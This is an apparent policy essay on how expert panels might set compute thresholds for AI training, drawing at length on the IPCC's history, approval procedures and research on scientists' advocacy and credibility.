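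Bommasani finds no scientific consensus on whether to use compute thresholds. Some researchers support them if regulators design them well, others reject compute as a poor proxy, and others would use it only alongside more direct measures of risk. More data on ordinary models would not settle this. The catastrophes that a cap is supposed to prevent have not happened, so no one can use past cases to estimate how their likelihood varies with model size.

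The compute a model uses at inference, when it answers questions after training, further complicates setting a threshold. A model can often do better by reasoning for longer or by producing many answers and choosing among them. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews the existing threshold regimes and finds that they all count training compute and none attaches a duty to inference. It suggests that a capability needing 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in a model that uses more compute at inference. The figures are an illustration rather than an experimental result, but a hundredfold error would be as large as two years of efficiency gains at tenfold a year.

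*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) offers a rough correction by approximating capability as a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. If the two have equal weight, a hundredfold rise in inference offsets a hundredfold cut in training. If inference has half the weight of training, offsetting the same cut takes a 10,000-fold rise, which few users could afford. The right weights probably differ between tasks, so a regulator using this formula would need to estimate them as well as g.

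*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) noted that, for many techniques, more inference stopped helping past a certain point. It still called inference a big challenge for compute thresholds, and proposed covering models above 10²⁶ FLOP of pre-training, as well as any model above a lower line, such as 10²⁴, whose later training lets it benefit from heavy inference. Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) adds that if dangerous amounts of inference need large chip clusters, a regime that already monitors those clusters might detect them. The right threshold therefore depends partly on what else the regulator can monitor.

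### The choices that evidence leaves open

Somebody has to decide which harms the threshold is for. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe itself, if it could substantially help develop such a model, or if somebody could modify it to do either. The second and third criteria are reasonable, and each would lower the threshold, since a model that can speed up AI research may need less compute than one that can cause a disaster on its own.

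Covering more ordinary harms would require a much lower threshold. *Small models, big threats* (2026) finds that limits on access to compute leave enough for several kinds of harmful campaign, including ones that use fake images and cloned voices. The compute for one academic biomedical experiment could generate hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content. A limit low enough to stop this would disrupt work on spam filters, object recognition for self-driving cars, and call-centre transcription. Most advocates of thresholds accept that compute limits cannot deal with such harms. That is sensible, but it means deciding to leave the protection of some victims to other laws.

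A threshold also depends on how much risk is acceptable. Nobody can calculate the highest "safe" amount of compute without deciding whether safe means a one in a hundred chance of disaster or one in a million. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities, and that they prefer a conservative number because setting the threshold too high would be so harmful. The uncertainty is a matter of evidence, but preferring to err on the low side is a value judgement. Most readers who disagree with their cap probably disagree with that judgement.

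A safety margin combines evidence and judgement. Engineers add one because measurements can be wrong, but its size depends on how bad an error would be. The direction of the error also affects who bears the consequences. If a cap is too low, developers lose business, and patients may wait longer for a drug that a larger model would have helped to find. If it is too high, the harm could reach people in countries with no AI industry and no seat on the panel.

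The burden a cap imposes also changes over time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If developers could sustain that growth while a cap fell sixfold a year, the ratio of the compute they could use to the compute the law allowed would grow 30-fold a year. A panel would have to keep reassessing whether the cap's benefit still justified the burden.

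### An illustration with the evidence settled

Suppose the experts on a panel have settled all their scientific disagreements. They agree that there is a highest safe amount of training compute, and they share a median estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP. They also agree on the uncertainty, which follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. There is therefore roughly a two-thirds chance that the true value lies between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP.

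These figures are invented, but their spread is plausible. If the 41-fold gap that Mertens and colleagues found also follows a bell curve, differences between individual models account for a standard deviation of about 0.6 orders of magnitude, not counting any uncertainty about which capabilities are dangerous.

Let each order of magnitude by which the threshold is too high cost a, and each order by which it is too low cost b. Now raise the threshold slightly. If it was already too high, the change adds to the cost at the rate a. If it was too low, the change saves money or suffering at the rate b. Call p the probability that the threshold is too high. Raising it is worthwhile until

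a × p = b × (1 − p), which gives p = b / (a + b).

The best threshold is therefore the b/(a + b) quantile of the panel's estimate, the value with a b/(a + b) probability of being too high.

| Relative cost of the errors | Chance that the best threshold is too high | Best threshold (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Too low is 9 times worse (b = 9a) | 90% | 2 × 10²⁶ |
| Equally bad (a = b) | 50% | 10²⁵ |
| Too high is 9 times worse (a = 9b) | 10% | 5 × 10²³ |
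| Too high is 99 times worse (a = 99b) | 1% | 5 × 10²² |

The thresholds span a factor of about 4,000, even though the people who favor them agree on all the science. The safety margin here is the distance from the median. Someone who thinks a limit set too high is nine times worse than one set too low wants a margin of about 1.3 orders of magnitude, and someone who thinks it is 99 times worse wants 2.3.

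Better research would narrow the disagreement. If the standard deviation fell by half, the person who puts the ratio at 99 to 1 would want a threshold of about 7 × 10²³, which is 15 times below the median instead of about 200 times. Values have less effect on the threshold as the evidence improves, but some effect remains until the uncertainty is gone. Delay widens the disagreement. If Epoch AI's interval for g is about right, two years without a review add about as much uncertainty as the example started with.

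The model makes some strong assumptions. It assumes that a single compute level separates safe AI systems from dangerous ones, although the danger also depends on a system's data, its purpose and who controls it. It makes costs linear in the logarithm of the error, so a cap a hundred times too high does only twice as much harm as one ten times too high. If harm grows faster, the best threshold is lower. The model also adds up costs that fall on different people as if they had agreed to share them.

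### Whether advisers can leave the choice to others

The argument from inductive risk is older than the IPCC. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) started from the premise that scientists accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so accepting one means judging how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical question.

In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas revives the argument against the older view that values may influence which questions scientists ask but not how they justify their answers. In her work on toxicology, she concludes that toxicologists should use their social and moral values to weigh the risk of condemning a harmless substance against the risk of clearing a harmful one.

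Ho and colleagues doubted one of their efficiency estimates. The LLaMA 3.1 family implied a 20-fold gain a year, while the other two families implied 4-fold and 5-fold gains. They kept the LLaMA 3.1 result because they had no strong reason to exclude it. That is a good scientific reason, but the choice of estimate makes a large difference to a regulator. Starting from 10²⁴, a regulator who relied on the LLaMA 3.1 result would set the cap at 2.5 × 10²¹ after two years, while one who relied on the others would set it at 4 to 6 × 10²². A regulator choosing between these caps should consider whether it would be worse to set the cap too low or too high.

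Richard Jeffrey's classic reply, in 1956, was that scientists do not have to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report how probable each one is and let others decide what to do. Betz, in *In defence of the value free ideal*, develops a broader version in which scientists state their uncertainty openly and word their findings so carefully that hardly any doubt remains. One such finding is that if efficiency rises sixfold a year, holding capability constant means dividing the threshold by 36 after two years. People with opposite views about AI can accept this because it is only arithmetic. Betz's model for this practice is the IPCC.

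Critics answer that advisers cannot hedge indefinitely, because a scientist who reports a probability of 70% has already accepted that 70% is the right figure. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, adds that advisers have to report in a form that policymakers can use, and that fitting their beliefs into it takes a value judgement. In the IPCC's vocabulary, for example, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. An author who thinks the probability is between 60% and 70% has to decide whether to use the word, which could overstate the probability, or avoid it, which could understate it. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, a reply to Betz, makes the related point that the IPCC still has to translate its claims.

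Jeffrey and Betz seem mostly right about bodies that only assess research. Choosing between "likely" and a vaguer phrase involves only small value judgements, and a panel can reduce them by publishing its full estimate. A body that must set a compute threshold cannot hedge, and postponing the decision leaves the old number in force. Rudner's argument therefore applies in full to whoever picks the number.

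That person does not have to be a scientist, and Jeffrey's reply is right on this point. Suppose a legislature tells the panel to set the cap so that there is at most a 10% chance that it is too high. In the illustration, the panel would look up the 10% quantile and report 5 × 10²³, which is a conditional recommendation on the five-step scale. The legislature would have made the main value judgement and could defend it to voters. It would still have to define "safe", or the panel would have to do so.

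The critics' argument also holds, and it matters more as the legislature becomes more cautious. If the legislature accepts a 50% chance of error, a panel would report 10²⁵ whether it thought the standard deviation was half an order of magnitude or one and a half. If the legislature accepts only a 1% chance, the panel would report 7 × 10²³ in the first case and 3 × 10²¹ in the second. The result then depends mostly on whether quite small models could be dangerous, the question on which the experts have the least evidence.

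## Does the IPCC's legitimacy depend on not prescribing?

People who think it does usually rely on three premises:

1. Governments endorse the IPCC's findings because the endorsement commits them to no policy.
2. Keeping assessment apart from policymaking protects the science from capture, and it protects weaker states from rule by experts who come mostly from rich ones.
3. Experts who advocate policies lose the public's trust.

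If all three premises are true, a body that prescribes gives up whatever makes the IPCC acceptable. The premises about governments and capture have to be checked against the IPCC's own history. Researchers have tested the premise about trust in experiments and surveys, but only for individual scientists and never for a body like the IPCC.

### What endorsement commits a government to

O'Reilly, Vardy and De Pryck attended twelve author meetings during the sixth assessment and conducted more than 200 interviews for *Inside the IPCC* (2024). They point out that virtually all the world's governments adopt the same reports, and they think the line-by-line approval gives the text an authority that lets climate diplomacy proceed. Governments seem to commit themselves to little by approving the reports. An oil exporter and a small island state can approve the same sentence about warming and still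 disagree about what to do, because neither has promised anything.

Jim Skea, who now chairs the IPCC, called approval high-stakes for governments in the World Economic Forum's *Top climate change scientist explains how to ‘get the work done’* (2023). Speaking as a co-chair of Working Group III, he said that what governments agree in the IPCC "will lock them in" when they enter climate negotiations. A delegate who has approved a sentence about methane, for example, will find it hard to dispute that sentence at the next climate summit. International court rulings have also cited IPCC reports, according to *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026).

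Skea also said that in the physical science working group, governments defer to the authors because they don't know enough to argue. In the mitigation group, he said, many officials are experts themselves, and the co-chairs have to stop governments from bending the wording towards their interests. This fits the premise, since mitigation is closer to policy and governments resist more there. But Skea attributes the difference to officials knowing more about mitigation, and his account can't show how much each factor matters.

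The dispute over when to publish the seventh assessment is better evidence. Robert Vautard, a co-chair of Working Group I, said that governments typically approve a timeline in "a matter of minutes". This one has taken them about three years, because the date determines whether the reports will be ready for the 2028 stocktake. Delegates accuse each other of politicising the IPCC, even though the reports are unfinished and won't tell anyone what to do. Lisa Schipper, an IPCC editor, says that some countries are using the debate to stall. Russia's economy ministry replies that tying the reports to the UN negotiations threatens the IPCC's independence, and that somebody could use the science to promote a climate policy they had already chosen.

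So governments will fight hard over a report that prescribes nothing if it feeds into a decision they care about. They seem to tolerate endorsing such a report because the decision comes later, in another forum, where each government can still say no. A compute panel's findings might take effect without that later decision. If a treaty automatically lowered the threshold by whatever factor the panel estimated for the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, governments would contest the estimate as fiercely as the threshold itself, even if the panel stated it in neutral language.

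### Capture, and who does the assessing

Fear of rule by rich countries' experts helped push the climate treaty negotiations out of the IPCC in 1990. This gave developing countries a separate forum in which to negotiate, which protects them better than a rule about how experts phrase their reports. The rule has not done much to equalise influence within the IPCC.

In 2010, the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC at the request of the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair, after disputes over the accuracy of its reports and its impartiality on climate policy. The Council's report, *Climate change assessments*, explains that each working group has one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. But one co-chair's country has to pay for the support unit of about five to ten full-time staff that does the group's daily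 work, and up to then only developed countries had been willing to. The review committee observed that the co-chair whose country paid generally had a particularly strong voice.

Fifteen years later, this arrangement left the IPCC vulnerable to a single government's decisions. In 2025, NASA ended the contract for Working Group III's support unit and abolished the post of NASA chief scientist, which the group's American co-chair held. Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* (2026) describes these events. Policy-neutral wording did not protect the group from losing its staff.

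The same goes for conflicts of interest. In 2010, the IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy for its chair, authors or support units, and critics had questioned the chair's work as an adviser to energy companies and a member of their boards. The review committee did not assess whether the criticism was fair, but it recommended a rigorous policy. A chair with a financial interest can distort a report that recommends nothing, for instance by influencing which experts write it. Pielke thinks something like capture has happened in Working Group III, where he sees the influence of a relatively narrow group of experts. If he is right, the rule against prescribing did not prevent it.

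The poorer states also disagree with one another about what they need protection from. In February 2025, the group of 45 Least Developed Countries said that delaying the next assessment would amount to "politicisation of science at the expense of vulnerable countries", according to TRT World's *Countries alarmed as US withdrawal delays key UN climate assessment*. Kenya and India want more time. Joyce Kimutai, who represents Kenya at the IPCC, says that a very fast process would not be inclusive, because researchers in countries with fewer resources struggle to publish in time or to take leave for unpaid work. Just over half of the lead authors and editors for the new reports come from developing economies or economies in transition, so the imbalance among authors is smaller than it used to be.

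India's representative, Thiagarajan Jayaraman, complains instead that the IPCC has sometimes "simply ducked" questions of equity, and that the models behind its emissions scenarios give too little weight to rich countries' past emissions and poor countries' need to develop. An expert panel that avoids prescribing policy can easily avoid questions about who should pay as well. That tends to suit the countries that would be asked to pay, and here it works against the weaker states.

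The premise therefore holds much better for the separation of forums than for the ban on prescribing. A country with no AI industry has good reason to fear a compute threshold written by experts from the countries that have one. A vote on the threshold's purpose and a budget that doesn't depend on one member would protect it better than a promise from the experts not to prescribe.

### Whether advocacy costs experts their credibility

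The InterAcademy Council's committee wrote, "Straying into advocacy can only hurt IPCC's credibility," and advised the IPCC's leaders to keep personal opinions out of their public statements about the reports. Respondents to its questionnaire had complained about statements by IPCC leaders that people could take for advocacy. But the committee did not measure any loss of credibility, and its warning concerned spokespeople more than the text of the reports.

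John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested a version of the claim in 2017. They ran a randomised experiment on a nationally representative sample of US adults, using Facebook posts in which a fictional climate scientist engaged with the public in a broad range of ways. According to the publisher's announcement, *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists*, the credibility of the scientist and his colleagues was unharmed in every case but one of the six, a call for more nuclear power. In a commentary published with the study, the climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the findings but warned scientists not to treat them as a "green light" to say anything they liked.

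The public may even want advocacy. Cologna, Knutti and colleagues (2021), in *Majority of German citizens, US citizens and climate scientists support policy advocacy*, surveyed climate researchers and members of the public. They found that 74% of the public in the United States and 70% in Germany thought climate scientists should actively advocate specific climate policies. People saw a hypothetical scientist who did so as less objective, though no less honest or trustworthy, and as acting more in society's interest. That is a reasonable trade-off for an individual scientist, but the IPCC would lose more by it because objectivity is the main thing it claims to offer.

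In the most recent experiment, reported in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026) wrote two versions of an article about replacing garden tiles with plants, both attributed to an invented professor. One gave only the facts. The other added advocacy, such as telling readers to get rid of their tiles, along with some remarks on uncertainty and a statement that the professor had removed his own. Members of a panel representative of Dutch adults each read one version, with either a bar chart or a stock photo, then rated the professor on nine qualities, including expertise, honesty and care for society, on a seven-point scale. The analysis included 996 responses.

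The researchers had predicted no difference, but the advocate scored slightly higher, and the result was statistically significant (p = 0.005) when they pooled the two kinds of picture. Average scores in the four groups were all between 5.1 and 5.3, with standard deviations of about 0.9 to 1.0, so the gain was at most roughly a fifth of a standard deviation. Readers of the advocacy text were no more likely to feel called to do something about their gardens.

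Advocacy may not have caused the gain. The advocating text was also longer and more personal, and people may have liked a professor who had dug up his own patio. Van Sebille and colleagues acknowledge that the topic was mild. Nearly everyone also rated the professor highly, which left little room for scores to rise.

They also found that readers who were worried about climate change rated the advocate above the neutral professor, while the least worried rated him below. This polarising effect was small (p = 0.029), and the researchers caution that it may not be causal. But it matters more for the IPCC than the previous result, because a panel that decides by consensus depends on its least convinced members. If advocacy raised the IPCC's average rating but lowered it among the governments most inclined to object, the IPCC would be worse off.

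Two further studies suggest when advocacy damages a scientist's credibility. *Controversy matters* (Beall et al., 2017) varied how controversial the topic and the proposed solution were. Van Sebille and colleagues read it, together with Kotcher's work, as showing harm only when a scientist backs a very specific or highly controversial policy. A compute cap is both specific and controversial. *Values in environmental research* reports two experiments in which scientists may have lost credibility by openly acknowledging their values. The effect depended partly on whether readers shared those values and on whether the scientist was assessing evidence or recommending a policy. This is a problem for anyone who wants a threshold panel to publish the value judgements behind its safety margin. The panel should probably publish them anyway, because being found to have hidden them would be worse, but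 it shouldn't expect openness to make it popular.

All of these experiments tested how members of the public respond to a single scientist. None tested how people would see an institution that changed its role, and none surveyed governments, whose acceptance the IPCC needs most. The results might differ for the IPCC because, as the InterAcademy Council's committee pointed out, people can mistake a representative's opinion for the IPCC's official position, however carefully the representative words it. Readers can discount one professor's opinion more easily than a statement made on behalf of hundreds of authors and nearly every government.

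Scientists also judge one another. Kotcher told Eos (*Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests*) that scientific fields put a lot of pressure on scientists to avoid anything that resembles advocacy. *Advocacy*, an analysis of interviews with 47 climate scientists, describes a worry that advocates might lose credibility with the public or with their colleagues, who are the only people able to judge whether the work is objective. If prescribing made good scientists reluctant to volunteer, the IPCC's reports would suffer even if the public didn't mind.

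How much trust a body loses by prescribing may depend largely on what people expect of it. Van Sebille and colleagues cite 2012 research by Rabinovich and colleagues in which trust fell when scientists used a persuasive tone instead of an informative one. This happened because the tone did not match what people expected of the communicator, and trust did not fall when the scientists were open about their motives. If that carries over to institutions, the IPCC would lose a lot of trust by prescribing, because it has promised for decades not to. A threshold panel that announced from the start that its job was to name a number would not be breaking a promise by naming one.

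### Calls to prescribe and calls for stricter neutrality

In December 2023, five IPCC lead authors told *The Guardian* that climate scientists should be able to prescribe policies and oversee how governments carry them out, according to Salon's *Climate scientists need power to prescribe climate policies* (2023). Sonia Seneviratne, an IPCC vice-chair, said it was becoming harder to stay policy-relevant without being prescriptive as climate change grew worse. She argued that at some point scientists have to tell policymakers that reaching the aim they have set requires certain policies.

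Seneviratne is asking for less than the headline suggests. "If you want this aim, you need these policies" is a conditional recommendation, and the IPCC already makes statements of that kind about emissions. Seneviratne would extend them to policies, which is harder to defend because several different policies can usually deliver the same cut in emissions. Overseeing implementation is different because it would make scientists responsible for what governments do, and the reasons for trusting an assessment are not reasons to trust its authors with that job.

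Gert-Jan Nabuurs, a coordinating lead author on three reports, complained that the IPCC's independent and guiding roles were becoming less evident and that countries were exerting more and more influence. On his account, authors who can't make hard statements about what governments should do have little to push back with, so the ban on prescription, which was meant to keep politics out of the science, gives politicians more control over the report.

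Not all authors feel this way. For *Value-Free yet Policy-Relevant?*, Gundersen (2020) interviewed climate scientists who had written for the IPCC and found that they held to the ideal of value-free science when advising policymakers and when speaking in public. But he thinks their views on scientists' moral responsibility, and their wish to be useful to policy, are hard to reconcile with that ideal. The five who spoke to *The Guardian* may have been resolving a conflict that many of their colleagues have left unresolved.

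Several scholars think the IPCC is political whether or not its authors admit it. De Pryck, in *Why the IPCC Can't Escape Climate Politics*, argues that it must accept its political role or become obsolete. She, O'Reilly and Vardy also describe how the IPCC gains credibility and legitimacy by claiming a clear boundary between science and everything else, although in practice its authors and delegates work out where that boundary lies.

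As the scholars argue, the IPCC prescribes tacitly, and governments still accept it, so its legitimacy doesn't depend on pure neutrality. It may still depend on the appearance of neutrality, because governments may accept the IPCC's prescriptions because they are tacit. A government that dislikes the heavy use of carbon removal in a set of scenarios can dismiss them as illustrations. It can't do that with a figure in FLOP that decides whether a company in its territory may start a training run. The IPCC's acceptance is therefore weak evidence that a threshold panel could prescribe openly and keep its legitimacy.

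Pielke, by contrast, thinks the IPCC's legitimacy rests on its mandate "to call things straight", and that it is drifting away from that mandate. His main example is Skea's speech at the COP29 climate summit in Baku, where Skea stressed urgency, said that renewables had by far the largest potential in the energy sector, and told governments that joining a pledge to cut methane could bring rapid results. Pielke would have the IPCC answer policy questions as an "honest broker", which means setting out the costs and benefits of a wide range of options, and even adding new options to that range. He argues that plenty of groups already call for action, and that the IPCC is the only body of its kind.

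That last argument is good and doesn't depend on any claim about public trust. Pielke's evidence of drift is more mixed. Saying which energy source has the most potential is comparing options, which assessments are supposed to do. Skea's remark about methane is closer to prescription, but he was still predicting an effect. Pielke objects to the choice of which true things to say at a summit, but an honest broker has to make that choice too. Pielke offers no measurement showing that policymakers trust the IPCC less as a result. He also thinks the latest assessment largely kept to its mandate on physical science, in the areas he knows best.

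### Whether neutrality protected the IPCC from rejection

In January 2026, the IPCC lost the support of its largest funder, the United States. In a memorandum dated 7 January, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), President Trump determined that remaining in 66 organisations was contrary to US interests and directed all departments and agencies to take immediate steps to withdraw "as soon as possible". The memorandum lists the IPCC among 35 non-UN organisations, although two UN agencies founded it. It lists the climate convention among 31 UN bodies, for which withdrawal means ending participation and funding "to the extent permitted by law".

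Carbon Brief explains that the IPCC has no formal exit procedure, because any member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization may take part. A government leaves by not attending, not nominating authors and not paying. The United States had already been doing all of this for most of a year. It missed the March 2025 session in Hangzhou, its first absence since 1988, and another in Lima that October. It also paid nothing in 2025. Over the IPCC's history, the United States had provided about 30% of voluntary contributions, roughly $67 million and more than four times as much as the next-largest direct contributor, the EU.

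American scientists are still involved. Carbon Brief counted 55 authors from US institutions on the three main reports, nominated through other channels. Universities and charities have raised money for their travel. But the US government will have no say over the reports' wording if it stays away. A later president could presumably bring the country back just by sending a delegation.

The White House justified the withdrawals by claiming that many of the 66 bodies promote "radical climate policies, global governance, and ideological programs", according to a fact sheet quoted in JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (2026). The US withdrew from the IPCC despite the panel's written rule against promoting policies.

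The other withdrawals make it hard to believe that the administration left the IPCC for breaking the rule, as someone who shares Pielke's view could argue. It left the International Cotton Advisory Committee, the International Lead and Zinc Study Group and a forum of European road research laboratories at the same time, so it wasn't choosing bodies by how strictly they avoid advocacy. Trump's first administration had also cut the IPCC's funding in 2017, years before the speech in Baku.

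Factual mistakes and a slow response caused the damage in the IPCC's other great crisis, in 2009 and 2010, which had little to do with prescribing either. Hackers released emails from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia, and critics found errors in the 2007 assessment, including one about how fast Himalayan glaciers were melting. The IPCC took more than a month after the glacier error became widely known to issue a statement, which still didn't say whether there had been an error.

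On the other hand, neutrality may have kept some governments in the IPCC. Its members still include oil exporters with strong reasons to dislike its findings. The InterAcademy Council's committee called governments' sustained commitment and "buy-in to the results" a mark of a successful assessment, according to a passage quoted in a reader comment on Gavin's *IPCC report card* (2010) on the RealClimate blog. Perhaps an IPCC that prescribed policy would have lost Saudi Arabia or Russia long ago, but no such body exists for comparison.

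The International Maritime Organization, which makes rules for ships, offers a partial comparison. In 2025 it was considering measures to cut shipping emissions. According to Carbon Brief, the Trump administration threatened countries and negotiators with tariffs and the loss of visa rights if they supported the measures, and the organization delayed them for lack of consensus. The United States has not pledged to leave the organization. One case proves little, but it suggests that governments leave a body that only describes, but stay in one that can bind them so that they can fight its rules. A compute panel with the power to make binding rules might therefore keep its members but face far more pressure from them.

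### Acceptance of findings and authority to decide

In an influential 2003 paper, David Cash and colleagues distinguished three qualities that scientific advice needs if it is to affect decisions. Advice is credible if its evidence and reasoning are scientifically sound, salient if it bears on the choices decision-makers face, and legitimate if the people affected believe that the process was unbiased and took fair account of their interests and values. They also warned that improving one of these qualities often weakens another.

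The IPCC regularly gives up some clarity and salience for legitimacy. Line-by-line approval gives governments a stake in the summary, but O'Reilly and colleagues found that editing for consensus sometimes makes the text less clear. Avoiding prescription helps the IPCC's legitimacy with governments that fear instructions, but it makes the reports less salient, which is Seneviratne's complaint. The IPCC has to make these sacrifices because it can't require anyone to accept its reports, and its standing depends on each government continuing to treat them as fair.

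A body with the power to set a binding compute threshold would be salient, since its number would change what developers may do. It would need credibility at least as much as the IPCC does. Unlike the IPCC's, however, its legitimacy could come from a treaty that named the goal, the body and the voting rule. A government that lost a vote would have consented to the procedure in advance, so it could think the number wrong and still accept that the body was entitled to set it. Nobody could accuse the body of straying into prescription, because prescribing would be its job. Even if prescribing would forfeit the kind of acceptance the IPCC has, that might not matter much for such a body.

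The same argument applies with more force to a panel that only recommends a number. It would have no treaty power, so it would depend on voluntary acceptance, as the IPCC does, even though it would openly say what the threshold should be. Some expert bodies in other fields have managed this for decades, but such a panel would have to earn its standing through the quality of its reasoning and its record.

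Consent by treaty covers only the governments that sign, so a cap on training runs would need the few countries where the largest runs take place. Consent can also be withdrawn. Every country joined the 1992 climate convention, and the US Senate approved it by 92 votes to 0, yet it is on the same US withdrawal list as the IPCC. Lawyers disagree about whether a president can leave such a treaty without the Senate, and the Supreme Court declined to settle the question in 1979.

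But leaving the convention takes written notice and a year's wait, whereas a government can leave the IPCC by missing a meeting. Under a compute cap, other governments could use that year to negotiate, tighten controls on chips or prepare for the cap to fail, while the departing country's developers remained bound. A treaty could set a longer notice period, but governments nervous about the cap would probably refuse to sign one that was hard to leave.

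## Which IPCC procedures work when the output is a number

Even a compute panel backed by a treaty would need a way to get from evidence to a number. The IPCC's procedures are the obvious ones to copy, but governments designed them for writing reports, and some work only because a report can include more than one opinion. The procedures were a list of 12 points in 1991 and now run to several dozen pages, largely because the IPCC has answered its critics by tightening its rules, according to Leclerc in *Procedures*.

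### What each procedure is for

Every report begins with a scoping meeting, where experts nominated by governments, observer organisations and IPCC Bureau members draft an outline. The governments in plenary then decide whether to commission the report and agree its scope, schedule and budget. Governments therefore choose the questions that the authors answer.

Under the IPCC's procedures, as amended at Batumi (IPCC 2013), experts normally get eight weeks to comment on the first draft, and experts and governments then get at least eight weeks to comment on the second. Each chapter normally has two to four Review Editors, who make sure the authors consider every substantive comment. Leclerc traces this role to 1996, when several American scientists, backed by lobby groups such as the Global Climate Coalition, accused lead authors of breaking the rules to undermine sceptical views. Once a report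 is final, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so outsiders can check how the authors responded to an objection.

Governments "accept" the long chapters, which means they consider them comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not debated the wording. The lead authors remain responsible for that wording. Governments "approve" the Summary for Policymakers line by line, which makes it hard for them to disown later.

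During approval, governments are supposed to consult the coordinating lead authors, who run the chapters, to keep the summary consistent with the findings. This is meant to stop delegates from agreeing on something convenient but false. After governments accept the chapters, the authors may also change them to match the approved summary, but must give the Panel a list of the changes.

Paragraph 10 of the Principles governs all these decisions. The IPCC and its working groups "shall use all best endeavours to reach consensus". If they cannot reach consensus on a procedural issue, they follow the general regulations of the World Meteorological Organization. If they cannot reach it on a report, "differing views shall be explained and, upon request, recorded".

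When its members cannot agree, the IPCC can record their differing views. This makes sense for a report, because readers can learn something from the disagreement, but it fails for a threshold, because recording two different numbers does not set a limit.

### How delegates agree on numbers

IPCC summaries contain many numbers, and governments manage to agree on them. The *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014) by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers UN environmental talks, describes how they did so in Berlin, where Working Group III met to approve its summary on mitigation.

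One way is to make the number less precise. The authors had written that about 1,100 of the 2,000 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide emitted between 1750 and 2010 dated from the last 40 years of that period. China questioned their high confidence in this, so the delegates replaced the figures with "about half".

The Panel can also add a number. When governments met at Interlaken in 2023 to approve the summary of the whole sixth assessment, the draft concentrated on emissions since 1990. India and others wanted the earlier period included too, because it makes rich countries' share of responsibility more visible. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023), the Panel gave the share of emissions from each period, 58% for 1850–1989 and 42% for 1990–2019.

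Delegates can also state more clearly the conditions a number depends on. The most disputed figure in Berlin was a 40–70% cut in global emissions by 2050. Several developing countries called it prescriptive and wanted it removed, while developed countries replied that it was descriptive because it came from a range of scenarios. The final text kept the figure, tied it to scenarios in which greenhouse gases reach about 450 parts per million in 2100, and gave the corresponding cuts for scenarios that reach 500 and 550.

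A cap has to be one exact number, so the first two methods don't work for it. The third method is more promising, but only for a panel's advice. It would produce the table of thresholds suggested earlier, with a different tolerated risk in each row. The Berlin session is some evidence that governments with opposed interests can approve a text of that kind. Governments would still have to choose a row somewhere else.

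### What Berlin cut from the summary

The Berlin delegates could not agree on how to group countries. The draft contained figures showing emissions for four World Bank income groups, from low to high. *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics* (Pidcock, 2014) reports that the figures showed emissions from industrialised countries had begun to level off while those from upper-middle-income countries were growing fast. Governments were about to negotiate what became the Paris Agreement, and none wanted that finding used against it.

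The authors had scientific reasons for using income. Of the indicators they had assessed, it was the most important determinant of emissions, and dividing countries into four income groups kept the differences within each group small. Opponents replied that income alone doesn't capture history, that using income at one date gives biased results, and that policymakers would carry the categories into the negotiations. A contact group argued over this for three days. On the last day, the authors offered to remove the word "income" from everything except a footnote on method, but some countries rejected that too.

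The delegates then deleted four figures and the accompanying text. Some governments wanted at least to keep the references to the chapters containing the material, but others objected, and the delegates deleted two of those references too. The material stayed in the full report. Saudi Arabia and twelve other delegations recorded reservations about the income groups that remained there (IPCC, 2014), but the Panel accepted the report.

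Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist and one of the coordinating lead authors, complained afterwards that governments had demanded changes on "purely political, as opposed to scientific bases". In July, *Science* published three commentaries by other report authors, which Pidcock summarises. David Victor and his co-authors wrote that a few countries can block findings that many scientists agree are robust. Ottmar Edenhofer, the co-chair who had run the session, thought the approved summary was still scientifically credible because the authors had kept it consistent with the chapters. Navroz Dubash and two colleagues defended government approval as what distinguishes the IPCC's work from many other technical reports.

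They can all be right, because the IPCC's reports have two layers. The summary lost an important finding, but readers could still find it in the chapters. According to the Potsdam Institute's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments*, this is the normal course when consensus fails, and the session may delete parts of the summary without changing the chapters.

If governments can't agree on a first compute cap and cut it from the treaty, the expert report behind it will still contain a careful estimate of how much compute is dangerous, but developers won't have to follow it. If they are revising an existing cap, cutting the new number leaves the old one in force. Either way, the members who wanted the cut get the policy they wanted, whereas the governments that wanted cuts in Berlin got only a less informative summary.

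Recorded reservations would work differently under a compute cap. The thirteen in Berlin did not harm the IPCC, since its report does not need anyone's compliance. A government that records a reservation to a cap is presumably claiming an exemption. That hardly matters if the country has no large data centres, but if it hosts one of the leading developers, the cap stops very little.

### A cap in a consensus plenary

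Suppose the cap is 10²⁵ FLOP and the treaty requires consensus to change it. If most members want to lower it to 10²⁴ at the annual review but one refuses, the cap stays at 10²⁵.

A member that blocks agreement at a review gets a looser cap without a vote, because the FLOP limit stays fixed while algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency rises threefold a year, which is at the low end of the published estimates, a 10²⁵ FLOP run one year later produces what would have taken 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the first day. After two years, the same run produces what would have taken 9 × 10²⁵.

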